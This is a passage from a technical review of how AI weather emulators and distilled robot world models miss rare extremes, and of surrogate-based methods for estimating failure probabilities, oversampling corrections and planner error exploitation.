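They trained five networks on each set and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023. The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate on global weather as the full and control versions, but they could not forecast the Category 5 storms. For Hurricane Lee, almost all forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5 pressure, below 970 hectopascals, while every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms stayed above 980. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training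 data, these networks predicted that it would weaken, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was unreliable.

Networks trained without strong tropical storms from just one region predicted that region's strong storms much better than networks trained without any, because they had learned from storms elsewhere. The training set with no strong tropical storms still contained many mid-latitude cyclones with equally low pressure, but these did not help because a different physical process drives them. This suggests that a robot's slips on one wet floor may help a model predict slips on another, while falls caused by tripping may not.

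If the teacher's training data doesn't include an event, examples have to come from elsewhere, such as verified failures or a physics simulator. KIT, the German university where one of the main studies of weather records originated, lists simulated extremes among the possible remedies (KIT, 2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) describes a plan to link AI and physics models in a feedback loop for the same purpose.

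A student can also get rare events wrong by accurately copying a teacher that is wrong. In *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026) trained an emulator on a coarse climate model for about 100,000 steps. The emulator reproduced the model's heavy rainfall well, but both produced too little compared with observations. They then fine-tuned the emulator for 2,500 steps. In a test where a high-resolution climate model stood in for reality, this corrected the frequency of extreme rain over land, even in a climate more than 3°C warmer than the fine-tuning data. The geographic pattern of change still came mostly from the coarse model. A short round of training on real or simulated accidents could also correct a robot's student model after distillation, but the result would need testing in conditions outside the fine-tuning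 data.

### Records and averaged forecasts

Other studies of weather extremes mostly show the effect of averaging, although they look like evidence of missing data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on cases where a location broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. In 2020 there were 162,751 such cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Across all weather, most of the AI models had lower average temperature errors than HRES, the European weather centre's physics model. In the record-breaking cases, HRES was more accurate at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and the shortfall grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

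However, each of these AI models gives a single forecast that is close to an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a perfect forecast has a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. On days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41°C, so a forecast of the mean is about 3°C too low. On days that beat the record by at least 2°C, it is 4.7°C too low on average. A growing shortfall therefore does not by itself show that a model can't extrapolate, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record*. They also compared the same kinds of models against a common set of reference data. For temperature records two days ahead, the choice of reference data reversed the ranking, but the AI models still had larger errors on wind records.

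Because of its loss, a model can miss extremes even when its training data contain them. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI emulators with three physics models on forecasts of six major heat events, made 10 to 15 days ahead. It counted temperatures at least two standard deviations above normal as extreme. FuXi and ArchesWeather had the lowest average temperature errors but caught fewer than 10% of extremes at most lead times. They still classified about 95% of cases correctly, but so would a forecast that never predicted an extreme. AIFS caught the most extremes of any emulator, 17.7% at ten days ahead, but the European physics model caught more.

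FuXi uses a separate network for days 10 to 15, and its maps become abruptly smoother when that network takes over. Decancq and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which rewards smoother forecasts as uncertainty grows. High recall can be misleading if a model predicts extremes too often. One American physics model caught 37% of extremes ten days ahead but predicted about 40% more extremes than occurred.

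Forecasts that sample many outcomes do much better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and a model based on GenCast, with the European centre's physics ensemble on heat in 2022. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for the GenCast-based model. A standard statistical correction after the forecast lowered the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so this simple step can also recover many missed extremes.

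A model can score better on record heat without better forecasting the records that occur. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored only the part of each forecast above the previous heat record. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 beat the physics ensemble by 20.8% on this score, but about 99% of the gain came from cases where no record was set. When a record was set, its full forecasts were 3.1% worse than the ensemble's. An engineer who tests a student model on falls should likewise report false alarms and missed falls separately.

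These successes are consistent with the cyclone experiment. A heat record in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data, but Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms in all regions from theirs.

### How HiRO-ACEv2 kept its extremes

Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*, built HiRO-ACEv2 to imitate a detailed physics simulation of the atmosphere at about a three-hundredth of its computing cost. A fast model simulates the weather on a 100-kilometre grid, and a diffusion model then adds detail down to 3 kilometres. They trained on nine simulated years and tested on a tenth. Given the correct coarse weather, the diffusion model came within 3% of the original simulation at the 99.9999th percentile, the level that one value in a million exceeds, for rain, wind and pressure. Reaching this took several changes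 to training:

| Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Training patches within 30° of the equator sampled eight times as often | Tropical cyclones were rare |
| Noise levels spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | Training seldom used enough noise for extreme rain |
| Separate networks for high and low noise | One network could not produce the strongest winds |
| Rain's weight in the loss cut to a fifth, for the low-noise network | Extreme rain dominated the loss |
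| Less weight on the lowest noise levels, for the same network | Training focused on fine detail at the expense of extremes |

The change to the noise levels matters because a diffusion model has to turn pure noise into weather, and extreme rain can be more than ten standard deviations from the mean. Only 2.6% of training examples had noise stronger than that under the earlier version's settings, compared with 28% for the new low-noise network.

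The lower weight for rain can make sense even in a model built for extremes. Under squared error, an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so a few downpours can dominate training and leave little capacity for wind. A rare event's contribution to the loss depends on the size of its error as well as its frequency, and engineers should measure that contribution before choosing weights.

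The last change adjusts the exponent $a$ in the weight for noise level $\sigma$, measured in standard deviations of the data:

$$\lambda(\sigma) = \left(\frac{\sigma^2+1}{\sigma^2}\right)^a$$

With the usual $a = 1$, an example with noise of 0.05 has 200 times the weight of one with noise of 1. With the chosen $a = 0.75$, it has 53 times the weight.

Kwa and colleagues made several of these changes together, so their results don't show how much each one helped. Peak winds tended to be too low in the strongest storms, even though the overall distribution matched. The total count of extremes can therefore be correct while the cases that matter most are wrong. Robots have far fewer rare events to learn from. On a grid this fine, one value in a million still means tens of thousands of values per year, although they cluster in a few storms. A robot's recording of a million steps would contain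 only one such value. Kwa and colleagues are now working on distilling the diffusion model, which will show whether a faster version can keep the same extremes.

### When the student is too small

The evidence on capacity is indirect, because it comes from small models that were not distilled from a larger network. Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025), in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, built a climate emulator with about 10 million parameters. In some places it made narrow distributions too wide, and adding parameters largely fixed this. But no change they made to the model corrected rainfall in regions with sharply different wet and dry seasons. They suggest that it may be hard to get diffusion models to produce separate groups of outcomes, especially groups of unequal size. Normal steps and rare slips are groups of this kind, so a larger student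 may not be enough.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including GenCast-mini, a lightweight version of GenCast. GenCast-mini beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time, but its score for wind records two days ahead was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, it predicted wind far beyond the old record almost seven times too often. Its size may not be the cause, because it also uses a coarser grid and older training data, and WeatherNext 2 predicted the same wind extremes about five times too often. A fair test of compression would be to train students of several sizes on the same teacher outputs and compare how often each predicts the hazard.

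### Asking the teacher for accidents

If the distillation set contains too few accidents, an engineer can use the teacher to generate more. WestWorld instead kept mainly the lowest-cost rollouts for fine-tuning, which left out most of the stumbles.

The engineer lists conditions that come before an accident, such as wet tiles, sharp turns or a weak grip, and collects or simulates starting states with them. The engineer then pairs each state with several actions, including risky ones and ones the planner proposes, and the teacher predicts what follows. If 5% of the predicted futures contain a fall, 1,000 futures contain about 50 falls, compared with one fall in the 10,000 ordinary clips. If the teacher outputs probabilities directly, every example includes the 5% chance of a fall, even if no sampled future shows one.

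The engineer should keep all of these futures, including the safe ones. Throwing the safe ones away would teach the student that wet tiles always cause a fall.

### How oversampling distorts probabilities

Suppose a robot falls on 2% of its steps on wet tiles. If the engineer raises the share of wet-tile clips in the training set from 1% to 30% but keeps every outcome, falls still make up 2% of the wet-tile clips, and the student can learn the right risk. If the engineer instead copies each clip of a fall 50 times, falls make up about half of the wet-tile clips. In general, including an outcome $r$ times as often, or multiplying its loss by $r$, changes its probability from $p$ to

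$$p' = \frac{rp}{rp + 1 - p}$$

With $r = 50$, a robot that refuses any step with a predicted risk above 4% would refuse steps with a true risk of only 0.08%.

There are two ways to undo this. The first is to multiply the loss on each copied clip by $1/r$. Fifty copies then count as much as the single original, so the average loss and the ideal probabilities return to what they were. Falls still appear in many more batches, which makes training steadier. But they again make up a tiny part of the average loss, so a student with too little capacity can still fail to learn them.

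The second leaves the extra emphasis in place during training and corrects the student's output afterwards:

$$p = \frac{p'}{p' + r(1-p')}$$

For $p' = 50.5\%$ and $r = 50$, the formula gives back 2%. It is the better choice for a student that predicts the chance of a fall directly, though the engineer should check its output against real outcomes because a small student won't match the formula exactly. If the student generates whole futures instead, its planner needs to weight each future with a fall by $1/r$ rather than simply count falls.

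Choosing clips by condition avoids these corrections only if the student can recognise the condition. If the student can't tell wet tiles from dry ones, raising the share of wet-tile clips from 1% to 30% raises the predicted risk on every floor from 0.02% to 0.6%. The small climate emulator built by Bouabid and colleagues had a similar problem. Its main input was the average global temperature, which was often the same in simulations of the pre-industrial climate and of 1850–1900. The 1850–1900 simulations supplied about half the training data at those temperatures, and their wind and humidity patterns appeared when the emulator simulated the pre-industrial climate. Removing all but one of the historical simulations from the training data eliminated the error.

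### Steering a video model towards failure

Some accidents are so rare that even well-chosen states seldom produce them. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, describe a way to search for them in a video world model. With a fixed sampler, the same starting noise, camera history and actions always give the same video, so finding a failure means finding the right noise:

1. The world model generates a video from random noise $\epsilon$.
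2. A vision-language model receives the video and a description such as "the coffee beans spill". The score is the logarithm of its probability for "yes" minus that for "no".
3. The algorithm estimates how changing the noise would raise the score, using an approximation that avoids working backwards through every refinement pass.
4. It changes the noise slightly in that direction and generates a new video, repeating this 10 times for robot arms and 20 times for driving.

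Without further limits, the search could find noise that produces absurd videos. The method therefore adds a plausibility score $C_{\text{pla}}$ to the failure score $C_{\text{sem}}$, and each update is

$$\epsilon_{i+1} = \epsilon_i + \eta\,\nabla_\epsilon\big(C_{\text{sem}} + C_{\text{pla}}\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The plausibility score favours noise that looks random. For the robot-arm model, the noise is a list of 57,600 numbers, and a random list of that size almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{57{,}600} = 240$. The score penalises departures from this length, as well as patterns that random noise would rarely contain. In a test with a simulated car, removing the plausibility score led the search to report failures that could not happen.

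Seo and colleagues tested the method on 100 recorded robot-arm failures. Steering raised the share that appeared in the model's videos from 54% to 94%. They also improved a robot's policy by giving successful demonstrations a tenth of the usual training weight if they failed in steered videos. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 attempts per task.

Steering also helps to test whether the teacher ever learned an event. A driving model fine-tuned on collisions could be steered towards them, but the original model, which had not trained on any, could not. Even with steering, the original model's videos matched the description of a collision less well than random samples from the fine-tuned model. The search can fail even if the model has learned the event, because the description may be poor or the vision-language model may give a high score to a video that doesn't show the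 event. But if the same search finds falls in the teacher and not in the student, distillation has probably lost them.

A steered video shows that the model can produce an accident but not how likely that accident is. If engineers added steered videos directly to the distillation set, the student would greatly overestimate the risk. It is safer to use steering to find dangerous combinations of state and action, then sample the teacher normally from each and keep every outcome. Seo and colleagues report that current models take several minutes per video, so this search is too slow for the robot's control loop and should be done while preparing the training data.

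## Estimating the chance of failure from a surrogate

Steering can show that a model can produce a fall, but whoever approves the robot also needs to know how often it will fall. Reliability engineers face the same question with structures, reactors and spacecraft. Failures are rare and each run of a trusted simulation takes a lot of computation, so engineers may instead run a fast surrogate a million times and count the failures. That count can be badly wrong even if the surrogate is very accurate on average, but a small number of well-chosen runs of the trusted simulation can often correct it.

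### The limit state function

A limit state function $g$ measures how far a system is from failure. Its input $Z$ stands for everything uncertain, such as the friction of the floor or the weight of the robot's load. The system fails when $g$ is below zero, so the failure probability is

$$P_f = P\big(g(Z) < 0\big)$$

For a walking robot, $g$ could be the lowest height its body reaches, minus the height that counts as a fall. The inputs where $g = 0$ form the boundary between safety and failure.

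The simplest way to estimate $P_f$ is by plain sampling, which means drawing many values of $Z$, running the model on each and counting the failures. As a rule of thumb, Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, suggest observing at least ten failures. Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 100,000 runs, and the standard error is still about a third of the estimate. If each run included a single DINO-WM plan, at 53 seconds each, the planning alone would take two months.

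### Accurate on average, wrong about failure

Suppose $g$ is 0.001 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half, so the system never fails. A surrogate is exact where $g$ is 1 and 0.002 too low where $g$ is 0.001. Its average error is only 0.001, but it gives −0.001 on half of the inputs, so the estimated failure probability is 0.5 instead of 0.

Li and Xiu show that a surrogate's estimate of the failure probability can be badly wrong however small its average error is. In their simplest example, $g$ is zero everywhere and the surrogate is $-1/N$. As $N$ grows, the surrogate's error shrinks towards zero, but it still gives a failure probability of 1, when the true probability is 0. This happens because failure depends only on the sign of $g$, which a tiny error can change near the boundary.

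Few engineers would accept a real design this close to the edge of failure, but the same problem occurs in milder cases. Let $g = 3 - X$, where $X$ follows a standard normal distribution. The system fails when $X$ exceeds 3, which has a probability of 0.00135. A surrogate that is 0.2 too high everywhere gives 0.00069, about half the true risk. Another surrogate, $3 - 0.9X$, has the correct mean and explains 99% of the variance in $g$, but it gives 0.00043, less than a third of the true risk. Many students lose a little spread in this way, which is enough to hide most failures.

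### Using the expensive model near the boundary

Li and Xiu's remedy uses both models:

1. Draw a large number of inputs and compute the surrogate's value $\hat g$ for each.
2. Choose a threshold $\gamma$. Count an input as a failure if $\hat g < -\gamma$ and as safe if $\hat g > \gamma$.
3. For the inputs in between, called the buffer zone, run the true model and use its answer.

The estimate is

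$$P_h = P(\hat g < -\gamma) + P\big(|\hat g| \le \gamma \ \text{and}\ g < 0\big)$$

It can go wrong only where the surrogate has the wrong sign outside the buffer zone, and there the surrogate's error must exceed $\gamma$. This gives a bound:

$$|P_f - P_h| \;\le\; P\big(|g - \hat g| > \gamma\big) \;\le\; \left(\frac{\|g-\hat g\|_p}{\gamma}\right)^p, \qquad \|g-\hat g\|_p = \big(\mathbb E|g-\hat g|^p\big)^{1/p}$$

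Choosing $\gamma$ larger than $\|g-\hat g\|_p / \varepsilon^{1/p}$ is enough to keep the error in the failure probability below $\varepsilon$. With $p = 2$, the norm is the root-mean-square error. The surrogate doesn't have to improve, which suits a distilled student because its errors are fixed once training ends.

For the surrogate that was 0.2 too high, $\gamma = 0.2$ is enough. The buffer zone then contains the inputs with $X$ between 3.0 and 3.4, about 1,000 in every million. Running the true model on those 1,000 gives the same answer as running it on all one million.

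However, this choice of $\gamma$ requires knowing that the error never exceeds 0.2. Suppose the engineer knows only that the root-mean-square error is 0.2, and wants the failure probability to within 0.0001. The bound then requires $\gamma = 20$, which puts practically every input in the buffer zone, so the surrogate saves almost no computation. A low average error is not much help here either, because the engineer needs a limit on the surrogate's largest errors, which is hard to get for a neural network.

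Li and Xiu also describe a version that doesn't need $\gamma$. It sorts the inputs by how close $\hat g$ is to zero and runs the true model on them in batches, starting with the closest. It stops when a batch no longer changes the estimate. They tested this on a quantity that changes at a random rate, counting it as a failure if the quantity ended below half its starting value. The failure probability was about 0.0036. The surrogates were polynomials of increasing order, and each test used a million inputs and batches of 100.

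| Order of surrogate | True-model runs | Error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 428,900 | 0.0057 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.0025 |
| 7 | 6,000 | 0.0005 |
| 9 | 600 | 0.0006 |
| 11 | 300 | 0 |
| 15 | 200 | 0 |

An error of zero means that the result matched a million runs of the true model. With the best surrogate, 200 runs were enough to match it, not counting the computation needed to build the surrogate. The row for order 5 shows that the method can stop too early. It stopped after 1,000 runs because the latest batch had not changed the estimate, but the error was still about 70% of the true probability. The remaining mistakes were farther from the surrogate's boundary, where the method had not yet run the true model.

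Both versions can use surrogates other than polynomials. *A hierarchical neural hybrid method for failure probability estimation* (2019) uses neural networks, and *Estimating Failure Probability with Neural Operator Hybrid Approach* (2023) uses neural operators, which are networks that learn to map one function to another.

### A second surrogate for the boundary

The buffer zone can still contain many inputs, so one response is to build better surrogates for small regions. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (Li and Stinis, 2015) divides the inputs into cells and gives each cell its own simple polynomial.

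Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, fit a rough surrogate to the whole range of inputs, use it to find the buffer zone around the failure boundary, then fit a second surrogate to a few true-model runs inside that zone. In a test with two inputs, the true failure probability was 0.0254. The rough surrogate, fitted to 40 true-model runs, gave 0.0245. Adding 17 runs near the boundary brought the average estimate to 0.0255. Li and Xiu's method would have needed to run the true model on all 23,133 samples in the buffer zone. Limited to 17 of them, it gave 0.0268 on average, and its results varied about 14 times as much between repetitions.

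The saving depends on the buffer zone containing the true boundary. In a test with one input, the first buffer zone missed part of that boundary, and the estimated chance of failure was 0.1439 instead of 0.1462. Ten repetitions all gave the same wrong answer, so an engineer who judged the method by its consistency would have trusted it. Doubling the threshold removed the error.

These tests also had very few inputs. One, a simulation of a spacecraft entering the atmosphere of Saturn's moon Titan, had four. Polynomial surrogates need many more runs as the number of inputs grows. The walking Go1 has 37 inputs from its state alone, and the actions in a 40-step plan add more, so a fitted polynomial is unlikely to work there.

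### Sampling more often where failures occur

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $h$ that produces more failures than the ordinary distribution $f$. It then corrects for this by weighting each failure:

$$P_f = \mathbb E_{Z \sim h}\left[\mathbb 1\{g(Z)<0\}\,\frac{f(Z)}{h(Z)}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the example where the system fails if $X$ exceeds 3, plain sampling takes about 74,000 runs to get a standard error of 10%. If the engineer instead draws $X$ from a normal distribution centred on 3, half the runs fail, and about 340 runs give the same precision.

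The difficulty is finding a good $h$, and a surrogate can supply one. Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) used kriging, a method that gives both a prediction of $g$ and a standard deviation for every input. From these they calculated $\pi(z)$, the probability that $g$ is below zero at $z$ given what the surrogate has learned. They sampled inputs in proportion to $\pi(z) f(z)$ and split the failure probability into two factors:

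$$P_f = \underbrace{\mathbb E_{f}[\pi(Z)]}_{\text{surrogate only}} \times \underbrace{\mathbb E_{h}\left[\frac{\mathbb 1\{g(Z)<0\}}{\pi(Z)}\right]}_{\text{correction from the true model}}$$

Estimating the first factor requires no runs of the true model, but this factor combines the system's chance of failure with the surrogate's uncertainty about where the failure boundary is. The second factor corrects for this and equals 1 if the surrogate is perfect.

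The method was tested on a metal plate with eight holes and randomly varying stiffness, described by 20 random inputs. It used 1,000 runs to build the surrogate and 250 for the correction, and estimated the failure probability at 1.41 in 100,000. The surrogate alone gave about twice that. The reference method took 25,000 runs and gave 1.70 in 100,000, which is consistent with the corrected estimate given the error in both. Plain sampling would have needed about seven million runs for the same precision.

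*An efficient surrogate-based method for computing rare failure probability* (Li, Li and Xiu, 2011) combined importance sampling with the buffer zone. In many cases, several hundred samples were enough to estimate failure probabilities between one in a million and one in a trillion.

Importance sampling requires an $h$ that can produce every kind of failure, and distillation can remove some kinds. Suppose half of a robot's falls come from slips and half from tripping, and a DMD student has dropped the slips. If the engineer uses the student to choose inputs, none of them will lead to a slip. The estimate will be half the true value, and the engineer will not be able to tell from the samples. Drawing some inputs from the ordinary distribution helps in principle, but if slips are rare, those few samples will probably miss them too.

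### Letting a weather emulator pick the runs

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, found a way to use an unreliable surrogate without counting any of its failures. Their true model was PlaSim, a physics-based climate model simple enough to run tens of thousands of times. They trained an AI emulator on 100 simulated years and used it to study week-long heat waves over France and the US Midwest.

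The algorithm starts 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July with slightly different conditions. It can select among them every five days, but it skips the first three selections so that the runs have time to diverge. At each selection, the emulator makes 100 forecasts from every run and averages the temperature they predict for the first week of August. The algorithm tends to stop runs with cool forecasts and copy those with hot ones, adding a small disturbance so that the copies separate. It also gives each run a weight that undoes the effect of the selection. If a run would get two copies on average, each copy counts half. Because of these weights, a poor emulator makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

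Lancelin and colleagues checked the results against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs. The 400 selected runs gave accurate probabilities for heat waves as rare as one in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs were reliable only up to about one in 50. An older version of the method copied the runs that were already hot. It found almost no heat waves rarer than one in 100 years, which falsely suggested that heat waves had an upper limit.

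They also ran the emulator by itself 50,000 times and counted its heat waves. The resulting probabilities were wrong even for events expected once in a few decades. For France, the emulator was right at about one in 2,000 years, but only because its curve crossed the true one there, so an engineer who checked only that level would have missed the errors elsewhere.

For events expected once in 10,000 years, the method usually cut the number of PlaSim runs by a factor of more than 100. The exception was the precision of the France estimate, for which the gain peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

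These factors leave out the time spent running the emulator. That is reasonable for a full climate model, which can be 10,000 times slower than its emulator, but the emulator here was only about ten times faster than PlaSim. The same problem would affect many distilled students. GenCast's one-pass student is 5.2 times faster than its teacher, so 100 student forecasts take as long as about 19 teacher forecasts. A robot's student could rank the teacher's rollouts by predicted body height in the same way, but it would have to be much faster than its teacher or make far fewer forecasts.

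### Upper bounds and clean rollouts

An estimate that is right on average may not satisfy whoever has to approve a dangerous system. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews the alternatives. Most methods are proven to converge to the true probability as the number of runs grows, but this offers little assurance when only a few hundred runs are feasible. Bousquet argues for upper bounds that hold for a finite number of runs and are ideally of the same order of magnitude as the true probability.

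One approach is to bias the surrogate towards predicting failure. If the engineer knows that the surrogate $3.2 - X$ is never more than 0.3 too high, subtracting 0.3 gives a failure probability of 0.0019, which is above the true 0.00135. Another approach uses a known property of the system. For example, if more speed can only reduce a robot's margin, one safe run at a given speed shows that all slower runs under the same conditions are safe. Such properties are hard to verify. A third method, based on kriging, took about 200 true-model runs on an industrial problem with only two inputs. Bousquet concludes that providing suitable guarantees for certification with surrogates remains a "tough problem".

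The simplest upper bound needs no surrogate. If a system fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ runs produce no failures, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 3,000 rollouts without a failure, that limit is about 1 in 1,000. One failure among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 1 in 630. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower.

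The runs have to be independent. If an engineer starts 100 rollouts from each of 30 states, and the starting state largely decides whether the robot falls, the test is closer to 30 independent runs than to 3,000 and supports only the claim that the chance of a fall is below 1 in 10. The engineer also has to choose the student before the test. If 20 students each fall on average once in 1,000 rollouts, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them completes 3,000 rollouts without a fall.

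*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects and how long it followed the patients. Both questions apply to rollouts. If the software that detects falls misses half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$. A rollout that ends after two seconds can't show a fall that would have happened later.

The limit applies only to the model that produced the rollouts. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows this with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The audit rebuilt a learned simulator from 10,000 recorded time steps of walking, none of which showed a fall, and trained control policies inside it. In the simulators that used a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In physics simulation, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. By the 3/n rule, their true fall rate there was above 96%. Running 100,000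 more episodes in the learned simulator would have made the 0.2% figure more precise, but no closer to the fall rate in physics simulation.

A learned model can also overestimate the chance of failure. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) compared a driving world model with its simulator on 512 trajectories with identical actions and found that the world model overestimated the probability of severe penalties, such as those for collisions. A failure count from a learned model therefore cannot be treated as an upper or lower bound until someone has compared it with the real system.

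### When the true model is also learned

Reliability methods assume that the slow model is right. For a distilled world model, the slow model is the teacher, which is itself an approximation. Suppose a robot falls in 2% of its walks, the teacher predicts 0.5% and the student 0.1%. Even if applied perfectly, Li and Xiu's method would only raise the estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Lancelin and colleagues likewise did not test whether PlaSim's heat waves are as frequent as real ones.

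The teacher may also be weakest near the boundary, where these methods rely on it most. If so, calling it there replaces the student's errors with the teacher's. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) reports that when a robot's contact with an object failed, pretrained world models predicted the outcome barely better than a model that assumes nothing moves. A world model can also predict a failure at the wrong stage of a task. In one WorldFailBench example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy failed during placement, but the world model predicted a failure during transport.

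A teacher that differs little from reality overall can still greatly underestimate the chance of failure. Jing Li's thesis, *Efficient estimation of failure probability*, derives upper and lower bounds on a failure probability from relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence. Such bounds can be loose. For example, if the teacher gives a fall a probability of 0.1% and the divergence of reality from the teacher is 0.01 nats, a simple bound of this kind allows a true probability as high as 0.8%.

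A generative world model also gives a different future each time it runs on the same input, which makes it harder to compare the student with the teacher. In the engineering examples, the same input always gives the same $g$, so the two can be compared input by input. Fixing the random noise allows this comparison only if both models turn the same noise into roughly the same future. A consistency loss trains the student to do that, but matching distributions with DMD does not. If the futures don't match, the engineer has to define $g$ for a whole plan, for example as 1% minus the plan's probability of a fall. Checking that one plan's probability is below 1% then takes about 300 teacher rollouts, even if none of them ends in a fall.

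The advice on where to use the limited runs of the true model does carry over. An engineer can treat the teacher as the surrogate and a physics simulator or the real robot as the true model, then concentrate the tests on plans that the teacher considers borderline. Some tests should go to plans it considers safe, because a teacher that has never learned about ice will not treat icy floors as borderline. The inputs should also come from plans that the robot's own planner chooses, since the failure probability depends on which plans it chooses.

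The time real trials take limits how low a failure rate anyone can confirm without trusting a model. At two minutes each, 3,000 walks would take 100 hours, and if none ended in a fall, they would support a rate below 1 fall in 1,000 walks. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take more than 11 years of continuous walking.

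## Testing the surrogate with the planner that will use it

How much harm model exploitation does depends on the planner as well as on the surrogate, so engineers have to test the two together.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose 512 plans are equally good, and the surrogate's prediction of each plan's cost has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and the lowest of 512 such errors is about −0.30 on average. The chosen plan therefore looks 0.30 better than it is. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, approximate this gap as

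$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $N$ the number of plans. The formula gives 0.35 here, which is slightly too high. The gap grows slowly with more search, to about 0.38 for 9,000 plans.

If the plans really are equally good, picking an overrated one does no harm. But real errors are larger for some plans than for others, and this affects which plans the planner picks. Suppose 12 of the 512 plans cross an unfamiliar surface, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The planner then picks one of those 12 in nearly nine decisions out of ten, although they make up 2% of the candidates. If that surface is ice, the robot will keep choosing to cross it. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't affect the choice.

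### Rounding errors that persist

Planners such as MPPI search in rounds, and an error that stays the same from one round to the next can pull the whole search towards it. *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* measures this effect in low-precision versions of TD-MPC2 and DINO-WM, which round the numbers passed between layers. At 3 bits, each number can take only eight values. Ordinary rounding picks the nearest, so 2.3 always becomes 2. Random rounding turns 2.3 into 2 70% of the time and into 3 30% of the time, which is right on average. Its typical error for 2.3 is larger, 0.46 instead of 0.3, but the error varies from one draw to the next.

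In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up and place an object. At 3 bits, the model's one-step prediction error was 0.22 with ordinary rounding and 0.39 with random rounding. Yet ordinary rounding lowered the success rate by 37.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for random rounding. Ordinary rounding clearly harmed planning in 44 combinations of task and bit width, and in 37 of them its one-step error was no larger than that of random rounding.

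Rounding errors mislead the planner because they repeat from round to round. In each of its six rounds, TD-MPC2's planner keeps the best 64 of its 512 action sequences and samples new ones around them. If all the plans were equally good and the errors were new every round, a plan would have a one-in-eight chance of reaching the top 64 in any one round and about a one-in-260,000 chance of doing so in all six. With ordinary rounding, the same plan gets the same error every time, and similar plans tend to get similar errors. An error that lifts a plan into the top 64 in the first round therefore tends to help that plan and similar ones in later rounds, and the search converges on plans whose scores the rounding happens to raise.

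To separate the effect of the error's persistence from the effect of its size, the researchers kept the same random rounding and changed only how long each draw lasted and which candidates shared it. The table gives the average drop in success across 19 combinations from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Rounding | Loss of success, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.6 |
| Random, one draw for a whole episode | 50.1 |
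| Random, one draw for each decision | 34.9 |
| Random, a new draw for every model call and every candidate | 29.2 |
| Random, a new draw for every model call, shared by all candidates | 4.0 |
| Ordinary, with the grid of values shifted randomly at every model call | 4.0 |

Random rounding did as much harm as ordinary rounding when one draw lasted a whole episode, and ordinary rounding became almost harmless when its grid moved at every call. Separate draws for each candidate plan did worse than shared draws because a plan can win a round just by getting a favourable draw.

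Results from other controls are mostly consistent with this. In three TD-MPC2 tasks, holding the random draw fixed reproduced 70–130% of the search's drift towards plans with favourable errors. Redrawing it at every call left at most 24% of that drift in the four tasks tested. With a single round of search, redrawing gave no benefit, as expected if the harm builds up over rounds. With 12 rounds, ordinary rounding reduced performance by 43–47%, and the redrawn version reduced it by 0–11%. DINO-WM on PushT was the exception. A fixed draw did not reproduce the drift there, so persistence may not fully explain it in that case.

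The remedy is therefore to share one random draw among all candidates and redraw it at every call. This needs no retraining and added at most 2.3% to rollout time. It removed at least half of the damage in all 19 Meta-World combinations and in four of five with DINO-WM. In a 317-million-parameter version of TD-MPC2, performance on a peg-insertion task fell by 98.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 4.4 with the remedy.

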